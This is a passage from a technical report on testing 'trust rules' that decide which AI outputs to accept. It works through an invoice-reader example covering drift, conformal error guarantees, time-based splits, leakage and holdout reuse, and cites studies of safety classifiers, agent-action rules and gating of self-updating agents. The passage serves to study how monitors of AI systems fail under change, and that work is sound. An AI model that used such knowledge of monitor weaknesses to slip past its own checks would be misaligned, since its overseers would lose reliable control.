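Suppose one large supplier prints its order number where most invoices show the total, and the reader often confuses the two. This supplier accounts for 12% of outputs, and 75% of those are wrong. The company's search finds the rule "IF the invoice is from this supplier, THEN flag." Of the 900 training outputs, 108 meet the condition and 81 of those are wrong. At the reader's average error rate, only 27 would be wrong. The difference is too large to be due to chance, and the error rate is the same in the held-out set from the same period, where 27 of the 36 outputs that meet the condition are wrong.

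In month 8 the supplier switches to a standard layout. In months 10 to 12, 72 of the 600 audited outputs meet the condition and only 18 are wrong. The condition used to be right 75% of the time and is now right 25% of the time. Because it applies to 12% of outputs, the rule's accuracy falls by 6 points, from 86% to 80%. No test on data from months 1 to 6 could have revealed this, however many outputs it included.

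If nothing else changed, the reader's accuracy has risen from 75% to 81%, and the rule is now slightly less accurate than trusting everything. But the error rate among trusted outputs is still 7%, because the rule flags all of this supplier's invoices in both periods.

Whether this counts as concept drift depends on what the company records. If X included the position of the total, the supplier's switch would count as a change in the mix of inputs, and a rule based on position would have kept working. But the supplier's name and the odd layout identified the same invoices in months 1 to 6, so audits from those months couldn't show which of the two mattered. *Beyond Discrepancy* (2024) gives a similar example where no amount of labelled old data and unlabelled new data can show which of two features to rely on.

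### The monitored system is updated

An update can change E even when the invoice and its true value are the same, because the new version may correctly read a value that the old one misread. The update often changes X as well, since the system produces the confidence scores. If the new version reports 0.95 where the old one reported 0.85, many more values will pass a threshold of 0.9, whether or not the new version is more accurate.

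The company may not know that an update has happened. According to *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), providers of language models change the weights, safety policies and serving infrastructure without changing the address that customers connect to. The paper cites a 2023 case in which the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10% between March and June. Customers also make their own changes, including new prompts and updated document collections (*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software*, 2026).

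*RADE* (2026) proposes a simple measure of an update, the probability that the old and new versions choose different outcomes for the same request:

D = Pr[ g(x) ≠ g′(x) ].

To estimate D, a company would run a fixed set of requests through both versions. An outcome here is a type of action, such as answering, abstaining or passing the case to a person. If both versions of the invoice reader return a total, but the totals differ, the change does not affect D, so the company must also check correctness. It also can't count on a warning sign to identify the outputs that got worse, because *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) tested possible signs on several model updates and found none that worked on all of them.

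Little research examines how sound rules fail in later periods. In *Beyond Component Testing*, Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) classified 262 papers on validating AI agents and found that only 14 mainly addressed validity over time.

### What counts as correct changes

E also depends on the auditors' standard. Suppose the auditors at first accept dates with one wrong number, as under Jin and colleagues' definition, but count them as errors from month 8. If 12 of the 213 trusted outputs in the held-out set are such dates, the new standard lowers the rule's accuracy on that set from 86% to 82% and raises the error rate among trusted outputs from 7% to 12.7%.

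New medical guidelines can have this effect. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists them among the causes of concept drift in clinical prediction models. The invoice company can at least repair its data without collecting new invoices if auditors relabel stored outputs under the new standard.

### People respond to the rule

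Nobody was using the rule in months 1 to 6, so even a perfect test on data from those months leaves out the effects of using it. *Performative Prediction* (2020) named this problem. A prediction is *performative* if acting on it changes the outcome it was meant to predict. Later work, including the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), writes D(θ) for the distribution of data after a model with parameters θ is deployed. The company tested its rule on data from before the rule was in use, but its new data come from D(θ). As *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes, deployment can affect both the mix of cases and how those cases relate to outcomes.

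Repairs are the most welcome example, and they can make a rule look worse at catching errors by removing the ones it was good at catching. Suppose the rule's flags lead the company to a faulty scanner that caused 48 of the 75 errors in the held-out set, and the rule had flagged all 48. Once the company replaces the scanner, outputs like those 48 are sharp, right and trusted. For every 300 outputs, 27 errors remain, of which the rule flags 12 and trusts 15. The share of errors it catches has dropped from 80% to 44%. Its accuracy is still 86%, but that is now below the 91% for trusting everything. Error among trusted outputs has improved from 7% to 5.7%. Similarly, *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) points out that doctors often predict a condition in order to prevent it, and successful prevention can make the model look less accurate.

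Other responses cause problems. A clerk who finds the flags tedious may adjust the contrast of a scan until the flag disappears, without making the reading more accurate. An auditor who knows that a value was flagged may judge it more strictly, which makes the flag look justified. And if the company checks only flagged values, it stops learning whether the trusted ones are right.

### What the company can correct without new labels

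For covariate shift, the company can *reweight* its old audits. Each old case gets the weight P_new(x) / P_old(x), the ratio of how common its kind is now to how common it was. Photos rose from 25% to 50% of invoices, so each old photo gets a weight of 2 and each old PDF gets a weight of 2/3. The weighted accuracy on the held-out set is 80%, so the company could have predicted the fall from the mix of new invoices, before auditing any of them. It can also use the weighted cases to choose a new threshold.

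Reweighting works only if P(E | X) has stayed the same, which Dolin and colleagues say is typically unverifiable in practice without explicit testing. The old data must also contain every kind of invoice that now arrives, and the weights must be accurate, which they may not be when each case has many measurements. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) tried reweighting on four classifiers that detect harmful prompts, which are not trust rules. For three of them, the model that estimated the weights separated old inputs from new ones perfectly and gave every old case the same minimum weight. The reweighting therefore had no effect, and there was no warning of the failure. Compressing the inputs to 32 numbers helped on the one shift where Leong measured the effect. The test was hard because the share of harmful prompts changed along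 with the inputs.

Under label shift, the company can work out the new error rate from the share of outputs that the rule flags, without any new audits. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) developed this method for classifiers in general in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*. The rule in the table flags 80% of wrong outputs and 10% of right ones, so if the error rate is p, the flagged share is 0.8p + 0.1(1 − p). When that share rises from 24% to 38%, solving for p gives 40%, which is the true error rate.

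The company can then set a stricter threshold, but it will trust fewer outputs. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) shows that any rule must flag at least (p − α) / (1 − α) of all outputs to keep the error rate among trusted outputs at a limit α, where p is the share of all outputs that are wrong. To get back to 5.3% errors when 40% of outputs are wrong, even a perfect ranking would have to flag 37%. The existing rule flags 38% and still has 12.9% errors among trusted outputs, so the company should expect to flag well over 38%. A new threshold also works only if the score still ranks outputs well. In tests reported in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025), classifiers that abstain when their confidence is low became worse at separating easy cases from hard ones as the inputs moved further from the training data.

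The calculation of p also fails if the assumption behind it is wrong. The same flagged share of 38% would result if the system's error rate had stayed at 20% and the rule's false alarm rate had risen from 10% to 27.5%, but error among trusted outputs would then be 6.5% instead of 12.9%. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that, without assumptions about the kind of shift, nobody can estimate accuracy on new unlabelled data. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) also shows that collecting more unlabelled data doesn't help, because it improves the estimate of P(X) but gives no information about how the labels changed.

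So when the link between conditions and errors has changed, the company needs new labels from a random sample of current outputs. It usually also needs them after a system update or when people respond to the rule, since both can change that link. Choi proves that calibrating on such a sample restores the error limit for molecule selection even if the old data no longer resemble the new, although the method may select very few molecules if the sample is small. *Abstention Spends Its Budget on Local Label Variance More Than on Novelty* (2026) tested another ordinary predictive model for molecules on new chemical families, with a 20% limit on bad selections. After calibration on familiar families, 30.3% of selections were bad, compared with 16.5% after calibration on new ones.

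### What theory can promise without exchangeability

*Conformal prediction* methods use past cases with known answers to guarantee a limit on errors. For an invoice total, a conformal method might give a range that contains the true total at least 90% of the time. The literature calls that share coverage, but this report calls it the *hit rate* because "coverage" can also mean the share of outputs that a rule trusts. Related methods, such as the one in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026), directly limit errors among trusted outputs. The standard guarantees depend on exchangeability.

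Without it, one can still bound the damage. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, give each past case i a weight and prove that, for independent cases, the hit rate falls short of its target by at most

2 × Σ wᵢ dᵢ.

Here wᵢ is the share of the total weight that goes to case i. The *total variation distance* dᵢ is the largest difference in any event's probability between the distributions of case i and the new case. If the data drift slowly, giving recent cases more weight makes the bound smaller, but it also reduces the effective number of cases, so the ranges tend to get wider. On records of Australian electricity use, the ordinary method fell far below its 90% target for a long stretch, while the weighted one stayed close to it.

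*Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) gives a version of this bound for a trust rule on language-model answers. For a fixed threshold, the share of all answers that are both wrong and accepted rises by at most the distance between the old and new distributions. In the table above, that share rose from 4% to 8%. The distance is 20 percentage points, so the bound allows a share of up to 24%. The bound is correct but too loose to be of much use, and a company would not know the distance anyway. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) describes estimating this distance from data as impractical.

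Another approach is to give up the frozen rule and keep adjusting the method as outcomes arrive. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) introduced *adaptive conformal inference*, which widens the next ranges after each miss and narrows them slightly after each hit. The long-run miss rate then approaches its target however the data change. With a 10% target and the step size that Gibbs and Candès used, the average miss rate after T checked outputs is within 181 / T of the target. For the invoice company's 2,400 audits a year, that is 7.5 percentage points. The guarantee covers only the average, so one month can still have many misses if other months have few.

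Larger steps would tighten the guarantee but make the ranges fluctuate more. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) prove in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* that some of this trade-off is unavoidable. Even a perfectly set method's average miss rate varies by chance, by an amount that shrinks like 1/√T. A guarantee whose margin shrinks no faster than this need not increase the order of magnitude of the method's error when the data turn out to be stable. To meet a stricter guarantee, the method must offset chance variation by deliberately making its ranges too wide or too narrow.

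A long-run average is also the wrong quantity for a trust rule. Kotte applied a fixed threshold and an adaptive one to language-model outputs. The adaptive version counts each flagged output as zero error, so it controls the error rate across all processed outputs, not the rate among trusted ones. When Kotte calibrated thresholds on one dataset and used them on another, where 40% to 84% of answers were wrong on average, both versions broke a 10% limit on error among trusted outputs in 14 of 16 tests. With milder shifts within a dataset, the fixed threshold broke its limit in 15 of 25 tests and the adaptive one in 1 of 25. The adaptive results call for some caution because the published formula lowers the threshold after too many errors, which would release more outputs instead of fewer.

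The method in *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) comes closest to what a company would want. With high probability, it keeps error among released outputs near the limit at every moment, not just on average. The margin above the limit has one part that shrinks as the system releases more outputs and another that allows for drift. The proof assumes a cap on how much the data can drift between recalibrations, because no method can rule out a sudden change that starts with the next output. The proof also requires an automatic check of every output, including those the system holds back. Kotte proves that under arbitrary change no method can give such a guarantee if it learns only whether released outputs were right. The invoice company audits 200 outputs a month, so it can measure how well its rule works but can't get a guarantee of this kind.

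## How to divide a deployment record in time

Theory cannot guarantee that the invoice company's rule will keep working, so the company has to test the rule on outputs it did not use to build it. Which outputs to hold back depends on what will be new when people use the rule. *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) recommends settling this before choosing a type of split, because the new thing may be a record, a person, a device or a whole site. For a trust rule, the period is always new, and the supplier and the version of the monitored system may be new too.

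### Random splits

In a random split, the company shuffles the audited outputs, learns the rule on three quarters of them and scores it on the rest. Applied to months 1 to 6, this is a good way to get a same-period held-out set, so it measures the same-period gap but not the later-period gap.

A random split of all 12 months is worse, because it lets the search use data from the future. For example, the supplier that switched to a standard layout in month 8 would have about three quarters of its new-style invoices in the training data, so the test score would describe a rule that nobody could have had in month 7. In *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026) tested models that locate people in mines from magnetic readings. They report the random split only as an upper bound, since it gave higher scores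 than splits by device or person.

### Cut-off dates

One way to divide a record is to choose a single cut-off date, train on everything before it and test on everything after it. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) does this for an ordinary predictive model of loans, training on data through the end of 2009 and testing on each year from 2010 to 2018. Any change made after looking at one year's results takes effect only from the following year.

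The design still needs a held-out set from the same period as the training data. *Drift Happens* (2026), a study of neural networks, splits every time slice 70/30, so each model has unused cases from its own period as a baseline for measuring decline. Without such a set, the invoice company could again only compare 91% with 80%.

Splitting the record at a single date also gives only one result, which may be unusually good or bad. In *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids*, Hoque, Sharif and colleagues (2026) scored an ordinary classifier that detects attacks on electricity grids. Its macro-F1, an average of F1 over the classes, was 0.96 on shuffled data, 0.80 with one cut-off and 0.88 ± 0.06 over eight cut-offs. Compared with the average over eight cut-offs, the single cut-off underrated the detector and shuffling overrated it. The recordings of each class lasted only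 minutes, so the experiment could not measure ageing over months.

Repeated cut-offs take more work and give a spread of results. With a *sliding window*, the training period keeps its length and moves forward. With an *expanding window*, it always starts at the beginning of the record and gets longer, which helps when errors are rare but keeps old patterns in the data. Here is a sliding window for the invoice company, with six months of training, a one-month gap and a one-month test:

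1. Learn a rule on months 1 to 6, skip month 7 and test on month 8.
2. Learn a new rule by the same method on months 2 to 7, skip month 8 and test on month 9.
3. Carry on until the fifth rule, learned on months 5 to 10, is ready for its test on month 12.
4. Report all five scores as well as their average.

Each of the five scores comes from a different rule, so their average estimates how well the company's *method* of making rules works shortly after training. To see how one frozen rule performs over time, the company would also have to score the first rule on months 9 to 12.

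The average need not count every cut-off equally. *Fold Weighting for Cross-Validation Under Continuous Distributional Drift* (Baranovski, 2026) compares three ways to weight cut-offs when choosing between settings of ordinary predictive models: equal weights, the last cut-off alone, and weights that shrink with age at a rate fixed in advance. Giving recent cut-offs more weight reduces the error due to drift, but it also makes the choice noisier because fewer cases decide it. In fifty years of US earnings data, the best single predictor of pay changed once, from sex to education in 1983, and equal weights were slow to reflect the change. Using the last cut-off alone was worst with small samples and best with large ones. In sixteen years of flight delays, the best predictor changed with the seasons, and equal weights did best from 250 flights a month upwards. Weights that shrank with age were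 never the worst of the three. A company with 200 audits a month therefore has little reason to rely on its latest cut-off alone.

Testing only on later data can also make a model look worse than it is. Mozetič, Torgo and colleagues (2018), in *How to evaluate sentiment classifiers for Twitter time-ordered data?*, compared six evaluation designs on 138 datasets. They used each design to estimate a classifier's performance from earlier tweets, then compared the estimate with its performance on up to 10,000 tweets that came next. Three designs were forms of *cross-validation*, in which parts of the data take turns as the test set, so a model may train on tweets that came after the ones it is tested on. These designs tended to overestimate performance. The three that always tested on later tweets tended to underestimate it, probably because they trained on less data than the final classifier.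 Random cross-validation gave significantly worse estimates than a blocked version that kept neighbouring tweets together. The best cross-validation design and the best design that tested only on later tweets did about equally well.

### Test-then-train

A rule that keeps learning needs a different test design. In *test-then-train*, each case first tests the rule and then becomes training data, so no case can influence its own prediction. Salvi and colleagues use this design for their driving monitor, which predicts whether the perception system is wrong. After each prediction, they update the monitor's running accuracy before training it on that case.

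The resulting score measures a rule that keeps changing, so it cannot show how long a frozen rule would stay accurate. The earliest predictions also lower an average over the whole record, because the rule has learned almost nothing at that point. Averaging over only recent cases avoids this second problem.

Label delay makes the design harder to apply. If an audit takes a month, the rule must not learn from an invoice until the day its audit result arrives. This is easy to get wrong when replaying a stored record, because the record already contains all the labels.

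### Splits by supplier and around an update

To test the rule on new suppliers, the company has to keep every invoice from some suppliers out of training. In a constructed example from Baygin and colleagues, accuracy was 93.0% when all medical centres contributed to both training and test data, but averaged 76.7% when each centre in turn was kept out of training. Individual centres ranged from 61.0% to 89.0%, so even the lower average would be a poor forecast for any one new centre.

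If the company holds back the same suppliers throughout the year, it can compare the effect of new suppliers with the effect of time:

| | Months 1 to 6 | Months 10 to 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Unused outputs from suppliers in the training data | Starting point | Effect of time |
| Outputs from held-back suppliers | Effect of new suppliers | Effect of both |

When two things change together, no split can separate them. In one of Platte and colleagues' mines, one person always carried three of the phones and another always carried the other two, so switching from the first group of phones to the second also meant switching people.

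A system update raises the same difficulty, since the new version's outputs also come later. The company can set its cut-off at the date of the update, learn the rules on the old version's outputs and test them on the new version's. The score then reflects the combined effect of the update and the passage of time.

To isolate the update's effect, the company can run the new version on stored invoices from before the change. If the auditors recorded the true values, and not just "right" or "wrong", the company can label the new outputs by comparing them with those values, without another audit. It then applies the frozen rule to both versions' outputs. Because the invoices are the same, any difference in the rule's accuracy comes from the update, apart from run-to-run variation. This tests only one update, and the next may affect the rule quite differently.

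### A plan for the invoice company

So far the company has set everything on months 1 to 6 and ignored months 7 to 9. A fuller plan uses the whole year:

| Period | Audited outputs | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Months 1 to 6 | 1,200 | Learn the conditions on 900 and hold back 300 |
| Month 7 | 200 | None |
| Months 8 and 9 | 400 | Set the threshold |
| Months 10 to 12 | 600 | Test once |

Half of the 300 outputs held back from months 1 to 6 could be a random sample from suppliers in the training data, and the other half could come from suppliers outside it. The company must also keep the second group of suppliers out of the threshold data, or they will no longer be new in months 10 to 12. With 150 outputs in each group, the difference in accuracy between them has a standard error of about 4 points, so the company could detect only a large effect of new suppliers.

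Month 7 is not used for training or testing because labels arrive late. Suppose auditors need up to a month to check an invoice. The company then won't have all the labels for months 1 to 6 until the end of month 7, so it can't use a rule learned from them before month 8. Testing on month 7 would measure how the rule performs sooner after its training period than the company could ever use it.

A gap between the training and held-out data also keeps related cases from falling on both sides of the split, such as an invoice from the last week of month 6 and the corrected version sent a week later. *Beyond Churn* (2026), which makes predictions about bank customers, leaves three months between its training and held-out data to prevent leakage. It also separates the cases used for tuning from those used for the final test.

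The same delay applies to the threshold, because the last audits for month 9 arrive during month 10. To reproduce live use exactly, a company would also leave month 10 empty and lose a third of its test data. But setting one threshold carries much less risk of overfitting than searching for conditions, so most companies could reasonably accept a threshold based on slightly more recent audits than they would have in live use.

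Setting the threshold on separate months keeps the search's lucky fits from affecting it. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) go further with safety classifiers that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They set the thresholds on data that differ in kind from the test data, so that a threshold cannot be tuned to the test conditions. In the invoice plan, the two sets differ only in their months. Once the threshold is final, the company should also apply the complete frozen rule to the 300 held-back outputs, so that both sides of the later-period gap use the same rule.

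Before anyone opens months 10 to 12, the company writes down:

- the rule, including how to compute each input and which version of the invoice reader it is for
- the threshold
- the main score and the definition of a correct output
- the acceptable result, such as at most 10% error among trusted outputs with at least 60% coverage
- the baselines, which are "always trust", a simple heuristic and the previous rule.

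The simple heuristic might be "flag every phone photo". If that is also right 80% of the time, the learned rule is no more accurate. The company should apply the rule and the baselines to the same outputs and look at the differences between their scores. An unusually difficult month tends to lower all the scores, so the differences are often steadier than the scores.

### Leakage

*Leakage* is when information that would not be available in real use reaches the rule before the test. A cut-off date prevents some kinds of leakage.

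Overlapping windows are one way for test data to leak into training. Platte and colleagues cut their magnetic recordings into windows of up to 700 readings. When each 700-reading window starts one reading after the last, neighbours share 99.86% of their data, so a random split puts near copies of most test windows into training. Among otherwise matched models, starting a window every 100 readings instead of every 2 lowered precision on the random split by a median of 0.256, though some of that loss came from having fewer training windows. For the invoice company, an input such as "average scan quality over the past 30 days" would overlap in the same way, and the empty month between the training and test periods keeps their windows from sharing data.

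Near duplicates cause a similar problem. Suppliers send the same invoice twice, or send a monthly bill that differs only in its date. Kramár and colleagues keep each prompt in only one of their training, validation and test sets. *Application of predictive machine learning in pen & paper RPG game design* (2025) puts all game monsters published on the same day on the same side of a split. The company should remove invoices sent twice. Monthly bills are less clear-cut because they will keep arriving when the rule is in use, so it makes sense to leave them in the later test and report a second score without them.

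Some inputs contain information from after the outcome. A database field called "payment reversed" is an obvious case. A supplier's risk grade is harder to spot, because staff may have lowered it after a run of wrong payments. A rule that uses today's grade for an invoice from month 3 is detecting the consequences of errors and will fail on new invoices. The company needs to keep dated copies so that it can use each input as it stood when the AI system produced the output.

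Preparing the data before the split can leak information from the test data too. In another of Baygin and colleagues' constructed examples, the labels were random, so no model could truly beat 50% accuracy. Accuracy was 93.3% when the input features were chosen using the full dataset first, and 51.7% when they were chosen using only the training data.

Developers' own knowledge of the test months is the hardest thing to keep out of the rule. Someone who dealt with complaints in month 11 will think of conditions that suit month 11, however carefully the company divides the files. The safest course is to freeze the rule before the test months begin and then wait for the new data. If the company has to use old data, the conditions should come from someone who has not worked with months 10 to 12.

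### Why a held-out segment wears out

If the rule fails on months 10 to 12 and the company tests a revised version on the same 600 outputs, the second score is likely to be too high, because the company is now using those outputs to choose a rule.

Several rounds of such choices can badly inflate the held-out score. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated 10,000 training cases and 10,000 held-out cases, with 10,000 features and purely random labels. The simulated analyst kept features that were linked to the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined 500 of them into a classifier. Its true accuracy was 50%, but it scored over 63% on both sets, so comparing the two scores would not have revealed the problem.

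Their remedy is the *reusable holdout*. The analyst works freely with the training data but can reach the held-out data only through an algorithm called Thresholdout:

1. The analyst submits a rule.
2. The algorithm computes the rule's score on both sets.
3. If the scores are close, for example within about 4 points, it returns the training score. The exact limit includes some random noise.
4. If they are further apart, it returns the held-out score with noise added and takes one unit from a fixed budget.
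5. When the budget runs out, the algorithm stops answering.

The analyst learns very little about the held-out set unless a rule has overfitted. In the experiment with random labels, this limit prevented the false accuracy of 63%.

The invoice company could not rely on the proof. For ten queries, a budget of one, a margin of 10 points and 95% confidence, the paper's formula requires about a million held-out cases. Dwork and colleagues do not intend those settings for direct use, and they used looser ones in their own experiment. The proof also assumes that all cases come independently from one unchanging source, so the method limits overfitting but does not protect against drift.

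A second idea in the same paper, that short answers reveal less about the data than long ones, is more useful for small samples. Suppose the company has tested five rules on the 600 outputs and is about to test a sixth. If it saw only "pass" or "fail" each time, there were 32 possible sets of answers, so they could have led it to at most 32 different sixth rules. Putting M = 32 into the earlier bound for a search gives a margin of 7.3 points, compared with 5.0 for a single rule fixed in advance. If it saw exact scores instead, each had 601 possible values, and the margin is 17 points. These figures assume that the outputs are independent and that nobody has looked at the data in any other way.

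REUSE, a method for AI agents that update themselves, applies the same reasoning. It reports only decisions and divides the allowed error among all possible histories of decisions, according to *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026). *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) reports that the share of false promotions (wrongly accepted updates) in live experiments fell from as much as 20.7% under existing methods to zero.

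Real test sets have often stayed reliable under reuse for longer than the theory suggests. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) cites an analysis of over a hundred Kaggle machine-learning competitions that found little evidence of severe overfitting from ordinary reuse. Models lost accuracy on newly collected versions of two famous image collections, by 3% to 15% on one and 11% to 14% on the other, but *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) attributes most of those drops to differences in the new images. These results are reassuring for benchmarks with tens of thousands of cases, but they are weaker evidence for a segment of 600 outputs, where chance has much more influence on which rule looks best.

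A company that collects new outputs every month also has the simpler option of freezing a rule and testing it on outputs that arrive later. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) requires each candidate update to be frozen before anyone collects the sample that will test it. If the invoice rule fails on months 10 to 12, the company can add those months to the training data, revise the rule, and test it on months 13 to 15.

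### How much 600 outputs are worth

If the 600 test outputs were independent, an accuracy of 80% would have a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 600), or 1.6 points. But outputs from the same month share suppliers, staff and software, so the rule's verdicts in a month tend to be right or wrong together. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, uses a standard correction for grouped data, the *design effect*:

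1 + (m − 1) × ρ.

Here m is the number of outputs in each group and ρ is the correlation between outputs in the same group. Dividing the number of outputs by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*. With 200 outputs a month and a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.05, or 10.95. The 600 outputs then carry about as much information as 55 independent ones, and the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 55), or 5.4 percentage points.

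Even a correlation of 0.05 means that the rule's true accuracy varies from month to month with a standard deviation of about 9 points, and three months are a small sample of that variation. The smaller figure of 1.6 points is still right for estimating how accurate the rule was in those three months, but anyone deciding whether to use the rule next year needs the larger one.

More audits in the same months would hardly help. Tripling them to 1,800 would reduce the standard error only from 5.4 to 5.2 points. Spreading the same 600 audits over more months does much better:

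| How the 600 audits are spread | Effective sample size | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month of 600 | 19 | 9.1 points |
| 3 months of 200 | 55 | 5.4 points |
| 6 months of 100 | 101 | 4.0 points |
| 12 months of 50 | 174 | 3.0 points |

Several later segments also show whether accuracy fell once or kept falling, which a single large segment cannot do.

The 6-point later-period gap now looks much less certain. The 300 held-back outputs from months 1 to 6 also have a design effect, and assuming the same correlation, the standard error of the gap is about 6.6 points, so a fall from 86% to 80% could easily be ordinary variation between months. The same-period gap is less affected because the training and held-out outputs come from the same months, so the effects of good and bad months largely cancel out.

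These figures assume that the correlation is known. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a formula that estimates the standard error from the data by checking whether outputs in the same group tend to be above or below average together. With few groups, such estimates tend to be too small, and *GYROval* (2026) cites about 50 groups as a common minimum. Anglin's simulations show that the interval must also be wider when there are few groups. With three months, the standard error is multiplied by 4.3 instead of the usual 2, so the 95% interval around 80% would run from 57% to the maximum of 100%.

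The company would do better to estimate the correlation from a longer stretch of its record. The result would still be rough because, as *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) notes, the design effect is an approximation for right-or-wrong outcomes. The calculation also treats the test months as typical of later ones, so it doesn't allow for a lasting change.

Invoices and suppliers also matter as groups, along with months. If six values come from one invoice, a blurred scan can make all six wrong. Baygin and colleagues point out that 600 recordings from 30 people count as 30 independent cases for a claim about new people. For a claim about new suppliers, the company should likewise count suppliers.

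### Refitting after the test

The drawback of holding back months 10 to 12 is that they are probably the best guide to month 13, and the rule is learned without them. By the end of the test, the newest data used to learn its conditions are six months old.

The usual approach is to test first and then refit on the full record with the same method. Baranovski's procedure also ends by refitting the chosen settings on the latest periods before deployment. The invoice company could learn new conditions on months 1 to 9, leave month 10 unused and set the threshold on months 11 and 12. It should not use all 12 months for both steps, because the threshold would depend on outputs that the search had already fitted.

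Refitting often helps. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) found that retrained versions of a fraud detector had F1 scores 6.4% to 9.5% higher on later data than an unchanged version, although each retrained version also declined over time. Fraud detectors are ordinary predictive models, and a trust rule may gain more or less from refitting.

The test on months 10 to 12 validated the company's procedure, but nobody has tested the new rule that the procedure has now produced. The 80% figure applies to the old rule. Baranovski's bounds have a similar limit, since they cover the choice of settings but not the error in the final fit. Testing the procedure at five earlier cut-offs would give the company more reason for confidence than testing it at one, because the company would learn how much rules made this way tend to vary.

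Before it switches, the company can also run both the old and new rules on the outputs of month 13 and count how often their verdicts differ, which requires no audits. If they differ on 3% of outputs, their accuracies in that month cannot be more than 3 points apart. If they differ on 20%, the old rule's test result is a poor guide to the new rule's accuracy, and the company should audit a sample of the disagreements before relying on the new rule.

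## Controlled tests of trust rules on unfamiliar cases

Testing a rule on later months requires a long record. A quicker test is to change the cases on purpose. The invoice company could learn its rule from PDFs and test it on phone photos in a single afternoon. Researchers have run similar tests with new kinds of question, longer inputs and text full of typing errors. Some of these tests were on trust rules, but others were on *safety classifiers*, which sort text or requests by whether they are harmful, so those results are only indirect evidence about trust rules.

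### New families of question

*Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (Lee, 2026) tested a trust rule for an AI system that answers business questions from a database. A small language model turns each question into a database query. A bad query can still run and return a plausible number, so fixed checks examine the query and its result before the user sees an answer. The checks look for problems such as retired columns, a missing date filter or an impossible value.

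The 400 questions come from templates, and Lee kept each template family within one part of the data, with 240 questions for development, 80 for validation and 80 for the final test. A random split would have put reworded copies of test questions into the development data. Lee's estimate of how well a confidence model would generalize was about five times more optimistic when Lee ignored the families than when Lee left out one family at a time.

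About half the questions have no correct query because they are ambiguous, ask for data that the database doesn't contain, or ask for a prohibited action. For these, the system should ask for clarification, decline or refuse.

The checks rejected none of 140 queries that Lee knew to be correct. But 14 of the 86 answers that passed in development were wrong (16%), as were 8 of 24 in validation (33%) and 15 of 41 in the final test (37%). With so few answers, chance could explain the difference between development and validation. In the final test, 13 of the 15 wrong answers were to questions the system should not have answered, and a check on a query's result can't easily catch those errors.

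Lee wanted a confidence score to catch errors that the checks missed. The original score was a hand-weighted formula that gave most of the answers returned during development the same value. Lee replaced it with a logistic regression fitted to the development answers. The new score fell as queries became longer and joined more tables, because the language model made more mistakes on such queries. If an answer scored below a threshold chosen on the validation questions, the system withheld it or passed the question to a larger model.

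On the validation questions, the threshold cut the share of wrong answers among those returned from about a third to zero. On the test questions, it cut the share only from 37% to 35%. Its net effect on the test was to remove two wrong answers and two right ones, and the system still returned all 13 answers to questions it should have declined. It declined 12 of the 40 answerable questions, compared with 8 before. Overall, it handled 43 of the 80 test questions correctly, two fewer than without the threshold. On the validation questions, the threshold had improved the total by only one question in 80, which gave little reason to expect an improvement elsewhere.

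The fitted model also ranked answers worse than the formula it had replaced. Lee compared the two on the 37 test answers that the system returned, using the average error among trusted answers as the threshold loosens from the top-ranked answer alone to all 37. This was 0.164 for the formula and 0.436 for the fitted model. A random order would average about 0.35, since 13 of the 37 answers were wrong. Lee attributes the fitted model's result to its training data, which included only questions that had an answer and so contained none of the mistakes that dominated the test. The comparison slightly disadvantages the fitted model because its own threshold had already removed the answers it scored lowest. The sample of 37 answers is also small.

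Lee had used the validation questions seven times by then, so the validation results were probably too good. The test questions also seem to have been harder. A larger language model that used none of these checks or thresholds handled 47.5% of the validation questions correctly, but 30% of the test questions.

Hand-written parts of a rule can overfit as well. The system used a list of business phrases to recognise ambiguous questions. Before the final test, Lee found that five of the phrases appeared nowhere in the development or validation questions but matched all 16 ambiguous questions in the test. They could only have come from the test questions. The system would have got all 16 right with those phrases, but it got only 4 right after Lee deleted them. Lee acknowledges that knowledge of the test questions may also have influenced other design choices, which the deletion can't undo. Other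 researchers can easily repeat the check by listing every condition that applies to test cases but to no development case, then tracing where it came from.

The system handled 24 percentage points more questions correctly than the larger model. However, the 80 test questions come from only 10 families. The 95% interval for the difference is 11 to 38 points if questions are treated as independent, and −13 to 56 points if only families are. The databases are synthetic, and one person wrote the questions, the rules and the labels.

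### Hand-written rules on an outside corpus

*AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) tested 170 hand-written rules for the actions of AI agents, such as commands and database requests. The rules give each action one of four verdicts: allow, warn, send to a person or block. They are for identifying dangerous actions, so they resemble a safety classifier more than a trust rule.

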